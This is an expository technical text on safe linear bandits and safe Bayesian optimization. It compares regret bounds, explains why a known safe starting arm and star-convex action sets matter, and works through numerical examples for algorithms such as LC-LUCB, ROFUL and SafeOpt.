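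This result can help when the action set consists of finitely many line segments from the origin, which Hutchinson and colleagues call a finite star-convex set. It does not help in a convex action set with more than one direction, where Δ is zero because there are safe arms arbitrarily close to x⋆ that point in slightly different directions.

Another algorithm, Safe-PE, is designed for finite star-convex sets and does not need Δ to be positive. It works in phases that double in length, starting with a single pull. Within a phase, it pulls the available arm with the widest interval. After each phase, it drops directions with low estimated rewards and lengthens the remaining arms as far as the cost intervals allow. The interval widths depend only on V, so each phase follows a fixed plan and the narrower intervals apply. One interval covers all lengths in the same direction, so a finite number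 of intervals covers infinitely many arms.

Safe-PE's regret is of order √(dT)/c² if the number of directions is much smaller than 2^d. This bound is smaller than ROFUL's by a factor of √d but larger by a factor of 1/c. With d = 100 and c = 0.1, the two factors cancel. In a ten-dimensional simulation, ROFUL had lower regret than Safe-PE despite its weaker bound.

### How the bounds compare

The table leaves out logarithms and constants that do not depend on the quantities shown.

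| Algorithm | Action set | Safe start | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues | Convex and compact, origin in the interior | Origin | √T with a known positive margin, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| SEGE, Khezeli and Bitar | Ellipsoid | Baseline arm | √T |
| Safe-LTS, Moradipari and colleagues | Convex and compact, contains the origin | Origin | d^(3/2)√T/c |
| LC-LUCB, Pacchiano and colleagues | Star-convex around x₀ | x₀ | (1 + (1 − r₀)/(c − c₀))·d√T |
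| ROFUL, Hutchinson and colleagues | Star-convex around the origin | Origin | d√T/c |
| ROFUL with a known Δ > 0 | Star-convex around the origin, one direction stands out | Origin | d²/(c²Δ) + √T/c |
| Safe-PE, Hutchinson and colleagues | Finite star-convex | Origin | √(dT)/c² |

The bound for LC-LUCB depends on the starting arm x₀ through the ratio (1 − r₀)/(c − c₀). The numerator is the most reward the learner could lose by pulling x₀ instead of a better arm. The denominator is the slack, which limits how far the learner can move away from x₀ before it knows the costs. If the starting arm is the origin, c₀ and r₀ are both zero and the ratio is 1/c, the same dependence on c as in the bound for ROFUL.

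The factor 1 + (1 − r₀)/(c − c₀) takes these values for good and poor starting arms:

| Reward of starting arm | Slack 0.4 | Slack 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 41 |

The bound on average regret per pull is this factor times d/√T, so the number of pulls needed to guarantee a given average regret is proportional to the square of the factor. A learner that starts from the worst arm in the table needs about 750 times as many pulls as one that starts from the best to get the same guarantee. A high reward at x₀ partly makes up for a small slack, because the learner loses little while it stays near x₀.

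These numbers are guarantees, so actual regret may be much lower. Pacchiano and colleagues did observe slower learning at lower thresholds in a ten-dimensional simulation that used the origin as the starting arm. LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS at all three thresholds they tried (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8), averaged over ten runs each.

### What no safe algorithm can avoid

Part of the slowdown is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for every algorithm that respects the constraint there is a problem on which its regret is at least

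max( d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(c − c₀)²) ),

if T is large enough. The first term already applies to linear bandits without a constraint. The second is the price of a small slack. To distinguish two costs that differ by about the slack, a learner needs a number of pulls of order 1/(c − c₀)². Until it can do so it has to stay near x₀, where each pull may lose up to 1 − r₀.

With r₀ = 0.2 and a slack of 0.02, the second term is about 95. In ten dimensions, the first term is about 53 after 100,000 pulls and 169 after a million. The slack therefore determines the lower bound in the shorter run, and the ordinary difficulty of a linear bandit determines it in the longer one.

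The slack can also shrink as the planned number of pulls, T, grows. If it is of order 1/√T and r₀ is at most 0.5, the lower bound grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. Without the constraint, regret of order d√T would still be possible.

The lower bound does not show that LC-LUCB is optimal. For a fixed slack, the lower bound's second term does not grow with T, whereas in the upper bound the ratio multiplies d√T. With a better algorithm, a small slack might add regret only at the start. Pacchiano and colleagues also leave open whether the lower bound's dependence on the square of the slack is right.

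### Why the learner needs a safe start

The learner has no data at the first pull, so it needs an arm that is safe under every permitted φ. Choosing the first arm at random helps only if the probability of an unsafe choice is at most δ under every permitted φ.

Safe-LUCB, Safe-LTS and ROFUL also assume a known safe arm, though they do not take one as an input. The origin has zero cost whatever φ is, so a positive c makes it safe with slack. Because the length of φ is at most S, all sufficiently short arms are safe as well. Khezeli and Bitar note that such a bound can also supply a baseline arm x, because its reward is at least −S‖x‖. This works only if the required minimum reward is below −S‖x‖.

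To explore safely, the learner needs a starting arm x₀ whose cost is strictly below c, because from an arm exactly at the threshold, even the smallest step in an unexplored direction might raise the cost above c. The learner must also be able to move gradually away from x₀, which is impossible in the plain multi-armed bandit.

If the learner does not know c₀ and r₀ in advance, LC-LUCB can first estimate them by pulling x₀ repeatedly. Up to logarithmic factors, this adds regret of order (1 − r₀)/(c − c₀)² or 1/(1 − r₀), whichever is larger. With r₀ = 0.2, the larger term is 5 when the slack c − c₀ is 0.4 and 2,000 when it is 0.02.

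Without a known safe arm, the safety guarantee is weaker. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) presents an algorithm for each case. S-COLTS is given a safe arm and moves its choices towards it, so it can satisfy the constraint at every pull. E-COLTS assumes that a strictly safe arm exists but isn't told which one, and it bounds only the total violation, by order √(d³T). For d = 5 and T = 1,000,000 pulls, this is about 11,000, or an average violation of 0.011 per pull, ignoring constants and logarithms.

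Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, still assume a known, strictly safe starting arm, which they call standard practice for constraints that apply at every round. Their learner can run the process that generates rewards and costs as a reversible quantum circuit. This reduces the number of queries needed to estimate a mean within ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors. As a result, the regret of their main algorithm grows with a power of log T instead of √T.

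The quantum algorithm does not need to know the slack. It pulls the safe arm until it has a sufficiently high lower bound on the slack, and only then tries other arms. Its regret bound still contains the factor 1 + (r⋆ − r₀)/(c − c₀), where r⋆ is the reward of x⋆. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order

(r⋆ − r₀)·min(T, 1/(c − c₀)),

which holds even if the learner knows the exact slack. For a reward difference of 0.8 and a slack of 0.02, this is of order 40. Quantum access makes the initial caution cheaper, but a starting arm close to the threshold still delays learning.

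## What convexity, star-convexity and compactness each do

Some algorithms in the previous section need the action set to be convex and compact, while others need it only to be star-convex with arms of bounded length. Papers often state these properties together, but they serve different purposes. Compactness bounds the width of the confidence intervals and guarantees that a best arm exists. Convexity and star-convexity ensure that the action set contains the arms between the safe starting arm and an untested one.

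### Compactness

A compact set is closed and bounded. Boundedness means that no arm is longer than some L. The learner needs this limit because the half-width β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) grows in proportion to the arm's length.

In the analysis of Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues bound the half-widths of all arms at once. After T′ random pulls, with high probability, none exceeds

√2·βL/√(2λ + λ₋T′),

where λ₋ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the random pulls. Random pulls of length 0.5 in two dimensions give λ₋ = 0.125. With β = 3, λ = 1 and 10,000 pulls, the bound is 0.12 if the longest arm has length 1, but 1.2 if it has length 10.

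If arms can be arbitrarily long, the confidence half-width at the next arm may never shrink. Suppose a learner pulls arms of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, all in the same direction. The half-width at the next arm stays at about √3·β, because the arms grow as fast as the precision does. Regret proofs add up the half-widths of the pulled arms and work only if the sum grows more slowly than T, which it doesn't here.

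If the action set isn't closed, a best arm may not exist. For example, if the set contains all lengths from 0 up to but not including 1, and reward equals length, then every arm has a better one. Regret could still be measured against the limiting reward of 1, but a learner that has to return the best arm could not do so. If the action set is compact, the certified safe set is compact too, so an algorithm that looks for the certified arm with the highest upper bound on reward always finds one. Hutchinson and colleagues assume a closed set with arms of length at most 1. Pacchiano and colleagues assume only the bound on length and take for granted that a best safe arm exists.

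A finite action set is always compact, because it is closed and its longest arm gives the bound L. Lindner and colleagues write that methods for safe exploration "need to assume a convex and compact set of arms" and that their own method does not. But their action set is finite, so of these two assumptions they drop only convexity. A finite set with two or more arms cannot be convex or even star-convex, because either property would require it to contain a whole segment, which has infinitely many points. Their method can do without the segments because their learner may pull an untested arm directly.

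### Arms between the safe start and an untested arm

If the action set contains the segment from x₀ to an untested arm x, the learner can pull the mixture (1 − α)x₀ + αx for any α between 0 and 1. Its mean cost is

(1 − α)c₀ + αφᵀx.

If c = 0.5, c₀ = 0.2 and no arm has a cost above 1, the mixture is safe for every α up to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, even if x has the highest possible cost.

Pulling the mixture also provides information about x. The learner knows c₀, so it can subtract (1 − α)c₀ from the observed cost and divide by α to get an unbiased estimate of φᵀx. The division also multiplies the noise by 1/α. For the same precision, the learner needs about seven times as many pulls at α = 0.375 as pulling x directly would require, and 100 times as many at α = 0.1.

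A convex set contains the segment between every pair of its arms, but the safety proofs use very few of these segments. To bound the regret of LC-LUCB, Pacchiano and colleagues use only the segment from x₀ to x⋆. Amani and colleagues assume convexity, but the corresponding step of their proof uses only the segment from the origin to x⋆. The learner doesn't know which arm is x⋆, so the set must be star-convex around the safe start x₀, meaning that it contains the segment from x₀ to every arm.

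Two drugs with adjustable doses that doctors cannot combine illustrate the difference between convexity and star-convexity. The action set consists of the segments from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which form an L. It is star-convex around the origin, where neither drug is given, but it is not convex because it doesn't contain (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint between the ends of the L. Star-convexity also depends on the centre, and the L is not star-convex around (1, 0).

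Some proofs also need short arms in every direction, a separate assumption that a nonconvex set can satisfy. Safe-LUCB's random pulls require the origin to lie in the interior of the action set, so that a small ball of arms surrounds it. As Pacchiano and colleagues point out, the proof for Safe-LTS even requires the whole ball of radius c/S, where S bounds the length of φ.

Convexity doesn't always make the algorithms easier to run, either. LC-LUCB has to maximise an upper bound on reward over the certified set, which can be intractable even if the action set is convex. The problem is easy when the action set consists of finitely many segments from x₀. The upper bound is a convex function of the arm, so its maximum on any segment is at an endpoint. The algorithm only has to find the longest certified part of each segment and compare the upper bound at the endpoints. Pacchiano and colleagues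 therefore replaced the unit ball in one simulation with segments from the origin to randomly drawn points on its surface.

Convexity helps with computation in a variant of Safe-LUCB. Amani and colleagues replace the ellipsoid of plausible parameters with a region that has 2d corners, so the algorithm solves one convex optimisation problem per corner. The new region is larger, and β grows by a factor of √d.

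### The shrinking argument

Even if the learner cannot certify x⋆, it can certify a shortened version of it. Suppose that the safe start is the origin, so x₀ = 0 and c₀ = 0, and that c is positive. Let w = β‖x⋆‖_{V⁻¹} be the half-width of the cost interval of x⋆. If the interval holds, the estimated cost exceeds the true cost by at most w, and the true cost is at most c because x⋆ is safe. The upper end of the interval therefore satisfies

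φ̂ᵀx⋆ + w ≤ φᵀx⋆ + 2w ≤ c + 2w.

Multiplying an arm by α multiplies both its estimated cost and its half-width by α. The upper end for αx⋆ is therefore at most α(c + 2w), which equals c when

α = c/(c + 2w) = c/(c + 2β‖x⋆‖_{V⁻¹}).

With this α, the arm αx⋆ passes the test for the certified safe set. The argument uses star-convexity only to ensure that αx⋆ belongs to the action set.

As w falls to zero, α rises to 1. By pulling αx⋆ instead of x⋆, the learner loses a fraction 1 − α of the reward, and this fraction is at most 2w/c.

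| Half-width w | α if c = 0.5 | α if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

α depends only on the ratio w/c. If the threshold is ten times lower, keeping the same α requires a half-width ten times smaller, which takes about 100 times as much data.

The half-width falls because pulls of the shortened arm also give information about the full arm. Suppose the arms are the lengths from 0 to 1 in a single direction, with φ = 0.5, c = 0.5 and S = 1. The best safe arm has length 1 and lies on the threshold. At the start, only lengths up to 0.5 are known to be safe. The table shows three blocks of 3,600 pulls, each at the length that the shrinking argument guarantees is safe, with β fixed at 3 for simplicity.

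| Block | Length pulled | V after the block | w after the block | Guaranteed length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 900 | 0.100 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2,737 | 0.057 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 5,119 | 0.042 | 0.86 |

Longer arms also give the learner more information per pull, since V grows with the square of the length. A learner that stayed at length 0.5 for all 10,800 pulls would reach V = 2,700, about half as much.

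Hutchinson and colleagues apply the same calculation to arms that may be unsafe. The derivation requires the upper end of the interval to be at most c + 2w, which holds for every arm whose lower end is at most c. The formula therefore also limits how far ROFUL has to shorten the arm it selects.

For a general safe start, Pacchiano and colleagues mix x⋆ with x₀ instead of shortening it. The learner can certify a mixture with a share of x⋆ of at least

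(c − c₀)/(c − c₀ + 2w).

Here the slack replaces c, and w is the half-width only for the part of x⋆ orthogonal to x₀, because the learner already knows the cost along x₀. With slack 0.3 and w = 0.1, the share is 0.6, as in the mixture from the earlier LC-LUCB example.

### Why safe learning can fail without these arms

Take an action set with only two arms, x₀ = (1, 0) and x₁ = (0, 1), and let c = 0.5. The learner knows that x₀ has cost 0.2, and it knows the rewards, 0.3 for x₀ and 0.8 for x₁. It does not know which of two problems it faces:

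| | Cost of x₀ | Cost of x₁ | Best safe arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.2 | 0.4 | x₁ |
| Problem B | 0.2 | 0.8 | x₀ |

Suppose the same algorithm runs on both problems with the same noise and internal random choices. As long as it pulls only x₀, it observes the same data in both, so it makes the same decisions. It therefore first pulls x₁ in the same round of both runs, or never pulls it in either, so the probability that it ever pulls x₁ is the same in A and B.

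In B, pulling x₁ breaks the constraint, so a learner that meets the every-pull constraint does it with probability at most δ. The same limit then applies in A, where x₁ is safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner in A pulls x₀ every time and loses 0.5 per pull. Its expected regret is at least

(1 − δ)·0.5·T,

which for δ = 0.05 is 4,750 after 10,000 pulls and 475,000 after a million. The regret grows linearly, and no algorithm can avoid this without giving up safety in B.

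Identifying the best arm fails for the same reason. The learner must return x₁ with probability at least 1 − δ in A and at most δ in B. But these two probabilities can differ by at most δ, because the runs differ only if the learner pulls x₁. Meeting both requirements would need 1 − 2δ ≤ δ, which is impossible for δ below 1/3, no matter how many pulls the learner makes.

Adding the segment between the two arms makes the problem solvable. If no arm's cost exceeds 1, the mixture with α = 0.375 is safe in both problems, as calculated above. Its mean cost is 0.275 in A and 0.425 in B. With R = 1, the average cost over 1,066 pulls falls on the correct side of 0.35 with probability at least 95%. In A, these pulls add about 333 to the learner's regret. The learner can then switch to x₁ and incur no further regret.

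In a remark on multi-armed bandits, where all arms are orthogonal, Pacchiano and colleagues make the general argument that no algorithm can solve the problem with a constraint on every pull. They introduce star-convexity as the geometric condition that lets the learner approach better arms gradually. They give the argument only in words, but it can be proved with a pair of problems like A and B. The conclusion holds only if an untested arm might be unsafe. If the known limits on φ guarantee that the arm is safe, the learner can pull it.

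*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) overlooks this exception in an example meant to show why it needs star-convexity. The paper studies a learner whose actions also change its state, but the example has one state and one step, so it is an ordinary bandit. The arms are (1, 0), which is the safe start, and (0, 1). Both θ and φ equal (0, 1), so the untested arm has reward 1 and cost 1, and the threshold is 2. According to the paper, the learner keeps pulling the safe start and never discovers the better arm.

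However, the paper also assumes that arms have length at most 1 and that φ has length at most √d, which is about 1.41 in two dimensions. No arm's cost can therefore exceed 1.41, so a learner that uses these bounds can identify both arms as safe from the start. The example works with a lower threshold and a second arm with a correspondingly lower cost, as in problem A.

The same paper shows that the learner doesn't need star-convexity under the weaker constraint on the average cost of a random choice. Randomising between two arms has the same average cost as a mixture of them that is missing from the arm set, though individual pulls may still be unsafe.

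### Certifying an arm from other safe arms

The two-arm problem is impossible because x₁ is orthogonal to everything the learner can pull. In a linear model, a gap between arms is not an obstacle in itself. Suppose an untested arm is a combination of linearly independent safe arms,

x = a₁x₁ + … + aₖxₖ.

Its cost is the same combination of their costs. If the learner pulls each of these safe arms n times, the half-width for x is β√((a₁² + … + aₖ²)/n). A safe arm is certain to pass the test once its half-width is at most half its margin, so

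n = 4β²(a₁² + … + aₖ²)/margin²

pulls of each arm are enough. The learner can certify any arm in the span of its safe arms in this way, provided that the arm has a positive margin.

For example, suppose the action set is {(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)}, with φ = (0.1, 0.2), c = 0.5 and β = 3. If the learner knows that the first two arms are safe, it needs at most 1,800 pulls of each of them to certify (1, 1), which has a margin of 0.2. The learner can therefore safely reach every arm, even though a set of three points is neither convex nor star-convex.

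The learner may need a very large number of pulls if the safe arms point in nearly the same direction. Suppose instead that it starts with (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) and wants to certify (0, 1), which has a margin of 0.3. It has to subtract ten times the cost of (1, 0) from ten times the cost of (1, 0.1), so the squared coefficients add up to 200 and the formula requires 80,000 pulls of each arm. If the learner could pull (0, 1) directly, 400 pulls would be enough.

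Convexity is sufficient for safe learning but not necessary. In the appendix to their paper on Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues extend the algorithm to a finite set of K arms that can change from round to round. Instead of convexity, they assume that in each round at least one arm is short enough to be safe under every permitted φ, and that random choices among these short arms cover all directions. They also assume that the best safe arm has a positive margin in every round. Safe-LUCB then still has √T regret if the learner knows a lower bound on the margin.

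The positive margin is essential in a finite set. Suppose x⋆ lies on the threshold, and consider a second problem in which its cost is higher by ε > 0. There x⋆ is unsafe, so the learner pulls it with probability at most δ during T pulls. With normal noise, the data from T pulls have almost the same distribution in both problems when ε is small enough. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the learner also pulls x⋆ with probability at most δ in the original problem. If the next-best safe arm has much less reward, regret grows linearly.

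This limit also applies in a star-convex set, but the learner can pull αx⋆ with α close to 1 and lose very little reward. Star-convexity also means that, if x₀ has slack and costs are bounded, a small enough step from x₀ towards any arm is safe. Together with x₀, the arms reached this way span all the others.

### The reachable set

Certifying arms within the span does not extend it, so repeating this step alone gains nothing after the first time. To reach new directions, the learner has to combine what it has learned with the bound S on the length of φ.

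Split an arm into x = u + v, where u lies in the span of the arms the learner can already pull and v is orthogonal to it. With enough pulls, the learner can estimate φᵀu as precisely as it likes, but the data reveal nothing about φᵀv. Let s be the length of the part of φ inside the span. The part outside has length at most √(S² − s²), so the highest cost that x could have is

φᵀu + ‖v‖√(S² − s²).

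If this is below c, the learner can eventually certify x. Pulling x then reveals the cost of a new direction, which adds one dimension to the span and may let the learner certify other arms. The reachable set contains every arm that the learner can certify by repeating this step. In d dimensions, the span can grow at most d times.

In the following example, S = 1, c = 0.5 and φ = (0.2, 0.3). The table gives the highest possible cost of each arm at three stages of learning.

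| Arm | With no data | First entry of φ known | Both entries known |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

At first only (0.5, 0) is certain to be safe. Pulling it reveals the first entry of φ, which makes (0.5, 0.3) safe to try. That arm reveals the second entry, and the learner can then certify (0, 1). If (0.5, 0.3) were missing from the action set, the learner could never certify (0, 1), even though it is safe with a margin of 0.2.

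The learner could not use this route with the certified safe set as defined earlier, because in a direction without data the adaptive interval is much wider than the bound S requires. With R = λ = 1, d = 2 and δ = 0.05, β is at least 3.4, so the second coordinate of (0.5, 0.3) alone would add more than 1 to the upper bound on that point's cost. The learner has to discard parameter vectors longer than S from its confidence set to use the route.

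The two-problem argument applies again to any arm whose highest possible cost stays above c. Some permitted φ agrees with the true one on the whole span but makes the arm unsafe, so the probability that a safe learner leaves the reachable set by pulling this arm is at most δ. The reachable set depends on the true φ, so the learner cannot compute it in advance. When the learner stops making progress, it can identify which arms are still out of reach, but not whether any of them is safe and better than the arm it has found.

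## Staying safe at every pull without a convex action set

If the action set does not contain the line segments from the safe starting arm to the other arms, a learner needs another way to judge whether an untested arm is safe from the arms it has pulled. It can assume that similar arms give similar results, or that the action set has the right shape in a few important places. If the constraint limits only the average cost, the learner can also choose its arms at random.

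### SafeOpt: certifying an arm from its neighbours

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the mean reward f(x) differs between two arms by at most L times the distance between them, and that the learner knows this Lipschitz constant L. The reward does not have to be linear, and the action set can be any finite set of arms with a distance defined on it. Every arm the learner pulls must have a mean reward of at least h, and it starts with at least one arm it knows to be safe.

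Their algorithm, SafeOpt, estimates f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process has a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the rewards of two arms are correlated. After some pulls, every arm has a posterior mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and SafeOpt uses the interval μ(x) ± √β·σ(x). If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval for a certified arm x, SafeOpt also certifies every arm x′ with

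ℓ(x) − L·dist(x, x′) ≥ h.

SafeOpt pulls only certified arms that are maximisers or expanders. A maximiser is an arm that may still be the best certified arm, because its upper bound is at least as high as every certified arm's lower bound. An expander is an arm that would certify at least one new arm if its reward equalled its upper bound. Among the maximisers and expanders, SafeOpt pulls the arm with the widest confidence interval.

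In the following example, eleven arms lie on a line one unit apart, with L = 0.5 and h = 1. Arms 5 and 6 are unsafe.

| Arm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The learner starts at arm 2. Suppose that after some pulls it has certified arms 1 to 3 and has these intervals:

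| Arm | Interval | Maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1.7 | No | Yes, could certify arm 0 |
| 2 | 1.75 to 1.85 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1.4 to 2.2 | Yes | Yes, could certify arms 4 and 5 |

SafeOpt pulls arm 3, which has the widest interval. The upper bound of 2.2 suggests that arm 5 might be safe, but SafeOpt uses this only to choose the next pull. It certifies arms using the lower bound, so it does not pull arm 5.

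A simpler learner always pulls the certified arm with the highest upper bound. Sui and colleagues compared it with SafeOpt on 100 random functions over a 50 × 50 grid, with 100 different starting arms for each. After 100 pulls, SafeOpt had found a better arm on average. The simpler learner sometimes got stuck because it neglected the low-reward arms at the edge of the certified set that it needed to pull to expand the set.

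SafeOpt's guarantee also requires a known bound B on the squared norm of f, a measure of complexity that depends on the kernel. With probability at least 1 − δ, every pull is then safe, and after enough pulls the certified arm with the highest lower bound is within ε of the best reachable arm. An arm is reachable if the learner can get to it by repeated certification with estimates accurate to ε. The required number of pulls is proportional to the number of reachable arms divided by ε², apart from factors that grow slowly for common kernels.

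The intervals in the proof are very wide. Their half-width is √β posterior standard deviations, where β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ) and γ measures how much t pulls can reveal about f. For t = 100, δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the half-width is more than 360 standard deviations. A user can choose a smaller β to speed up learning, but the proof then no longer applies.

### Why SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap

Suppose the learner in the example could measure rewards exactly. Arm 2 has reward 1.8, so it certifies arms up to (1.8 − 1)/0.5 = 1.6 units away, which are arms 1 and 3. Arm 1 then certifies arm 0, and arm 3 certifies arm 4. Arm 4 has reward 1.4 and certifies only arms within 0.8 units, so the certified set stops growing. The learner returns arm 3, with reward 1.9, although arm 10 has reward 2.5.

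The same happens with any unsafe gap on a line. If x certifies x′, every arm between them is closer to x than x′ is, so it passes the same test and must be safe. So x cannot certify x′ if any arm between them is unsafe. No other algorithm that relies only on L can do better, because pulling arms 0 to 4 cannot rule out that the reward keeps falling by 0.5 per unit after arm 4, which would give arm 7 a reward of −0.1.

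Arms missing from the action set are less of a problem. The learner could certify arm 7 from arm 9 even if arm 8 did not exist, because arm 9's reward of 2.2 is high enough to certify arms up to 2.4 units away. With more than one feature, the learner may also find a way around an unsafe region. Another remedy is a second safe starting arm on the other side of the gap. The learner could certify arms 7 and 9 from arm 8, and then arm 10 from arm 9.

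*BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to the control of thermoacoustic systems, also notes that the algorithm may miss safe regions separate from the initial safe set.

The value of L affects both safety and speed. If the user in the example set L to 0.2, an exact measurement of arm 3 would certify every arm within 4.5 units, including the unsafe arms 5 and 6. With L = 1, arm 2 would certify no other arm.

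Sui and colleagues point out that the learner can avoid choosing L by certifying an arm whenever the lower end of that arm's Gaussian-process interval is at least h. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) takes this approach and uses an optimistic test of whether another reading could expand the certified set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also defines the reachable set through the Gaussian process alone.

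Whether the learner can then cross a gap depends on the kernel. With a squared exponential kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−dist(x, x′)²/2), even knowing arms 0 to 4 exactly reduces the standard deviation at arm 7 by less than 1%, so the learner still knows almost nothing about that arm. A linear kernel, which Sui and colleagues use in a film-recommendation test, gives the same intervals as a linear bandit, so the learner can certify a distant arm from a combination of safe arms, as in the span condition.

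Smoothness is a weak assumption, so learning is slow when arms have many features. Hutchinson, Zibaie and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimistic Algorithms for Safe Linear Bandits Under General Constraints* that, for many popular kernels, existing safe methods converge exponentially more slowly as the dimension grows. They also note that existing regret guarantees for problems with a separate constraint function require the best safe arm to have a positive margin.

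### Safety relative to an unobserved baseline

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) keeps the basic structure of SafeOpt. It maximises one function under a constraint on another, and its learner pulls the maximiser or expander with the greatest uncertainty. Unlike in SafeOpt, the safety threshold is unknown. For example, a new blood-pressure drug should not do much worse than the standard treatment would have done for the same patient, but the standard treatment's outcome is not observed for a patient who receives the new drug.

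If Y is the outcome under the new treatment, Y′ the unobserved outcome under the standard one and ω the tolerated loss, the constraint is

Y − Y′ + ω ≥ 0.

The learner replaces Y′ with an upper bound from conformal prediction. It fits a predictor to one part of the earlier patient data, measures the prediction errors on the rest, and adds a high quantile of these errors to each new prediction. Suppose the predicted reduction in a patient's blood pressure on the standard drug is 10 points, and 95% of the errors are at most 4 points. The upper bound is then about 14. If the new drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points and the tolerance is 3, the constraint value is 12 − 14 + 3 = 1, so the drug passes. A reduction of 10 would fail, although it equals the prediction for the standard drug.

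The bound holds if the earlier patients are comparable to the new ones. If the new hospital serves an older population, the learner gives more weight to errors on older patients.

The method also replaces the every-pull constraint with a limit on the share of violations. At a permitted rate of 1%, a trial of 1,000 patients may contain ten violations. The learner widens its intervals when violations exceed their target rate and narrows them after safe pulls. When violations do not exceed that rate, the formula sets β to zero, so the learner certifies arms by their estimated constraint value alone. It may therefore try an arm that SafeOpt would reject, possibly one beyond an unsafe gap, which risks using up some of the permitted violations.

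In tests on a chemical-reaction simulator and film ratings, Avery and colleagues found that the method kept to the permitted rate.

### Segments only where the proof needs them

If the cost is linear, every point on the segment between two safe arms also meets the safety constraint, because the cost changes at a constant rate along the segment. Any gap must therefore come from arms missing from the action set. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car merging at an intersection. It can drive slowly and let another car pass, or accelerate and go first. The collision-avoidance system blocks everything in between, so the action set consists of two separate regions.

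Their setting is reinforcement learning, where an action also changes the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. With a single situation and a single step, the problem is an ordinary linear bandit. Put the safe start at the origin, with cost zero. Their Local Point Assumption then has two parts:

- The action set contains every arm within some distance b of the safe start, where b is small enough that all these arms are safe under every permitted φ.
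- If an arm's cost lies between c − ι and c, the action set contains the part of the segment from that arm towards the safe start on which the cost is at least c − ι.

With c = 0.5 and ι = 0.1, an arm at the threshold needs only the last fifth of its segment, while an arm with cost 0.3 needs none of it.

In the bandit case, the shrinking argument shows why this is enough. The learner first pulls random arms at distance b from the safe start until every arm's cost interval has a half-width of at most ι/2. If the best safe arm has a margin of at least ι, the learner can then certify it as safe. If the margin is smaller, the learner can certify a slightly shorter version of the arm. The shortening never exceeds what the second condition allows, so the shorter arm is in the action set.

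For two dimensions, β = 3, b = 0.3, ι = 0.1 and arms of length at most 1, the first phase takes 80,000 pulls. Halving either b or ι quadruples this number. The regret bound of Roknilamouki and colleagues adds a matching term of order 1/(b²ι²) to a term that grows with the square root of the number of episodes. They report that, with high probability, no violations occur.

In reinforcement learning, the initial exploration phase also stabilizes the set of actions that the learner can certify as safe. The value of a state depends on this set, and when the action set is irregular, a tiny change in the estimated costs can add or remove a whole region of certified actions. The estimated value could then jump, and the usual proof would fail because it would have to cover too many possible value functions. Roknilamouki and colleagues found that the earlier proof by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang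 had overlooked the value's dependence on the certified set, even for star-convex sets, and they repaired the proof for that case.

Some star-convex sets fail the Local Point Assumption, so it isn't simply weaker than star-convexity. For example, if doctors can give either of two drugs but not both, the set of allowed doses is L-shaped. This set is star-convex but doesn't contain a disc around the origin, so it fails the first condition. A single isolated arm at the threshold fails the second condition, but an isolated arm with a margin above ι is allowed because the learner can certify it directly.

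### Constraint sets with several parts

The safe region can also be irregular because the constraint is nonlinear. In the setting of Hutchinson, Zibaie and colleagues, pulling action x returns several noisy measurements with mean Ax, where the matrix A is unknown, and Ax must lie in a known set G. For example, an electricity company that sets prices has to keep the resulting power flows within nonlinear limits. The action set is still star-convex around the safe start. G may be a union of convex sets, provided each contains the same small box around the safe measurement, which we place at zero.

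One of their test sets is the union of the square with corners at (±1.18, ±1.18) and the diamond with corners on the axes at distance 1.59 from zero. It contains (1.59, 0) and (1.18, 1.18) but not their midpoint, so it is not convex. The learner can still shorten an arm without leaving the part of G that contains its measurement. If that part contains a box of half-width r around zero, then for any point u in the part, it also contains a box of half-width (1 − α)r around αu. For r = 0.5 and α = 0.8, this gives 0.1 of extra room in each coordinate. The learner can use this room to absorb its uncertainty about A, so the shrinking formula becomes α = r/(r + 2w), with r in place of the threshold c.

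The paper extends ROFUL and the method of widened reward intervals to this setting. Both have regret of order d√T, with a constant that grows as r shrinks, even if the best safe arm lies on the boundary. Finding the arm to pull can be difficult, so the paper also gives practical versions for particular shapes. For a union of m norm balls, a version of ROFUL solves 4md² convex problems before each pull, or 800 problems for two balls in ten dimensions. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of √d. Because every part of G contains the area around zero, this approach excludes constraint sets with disconnected parts.

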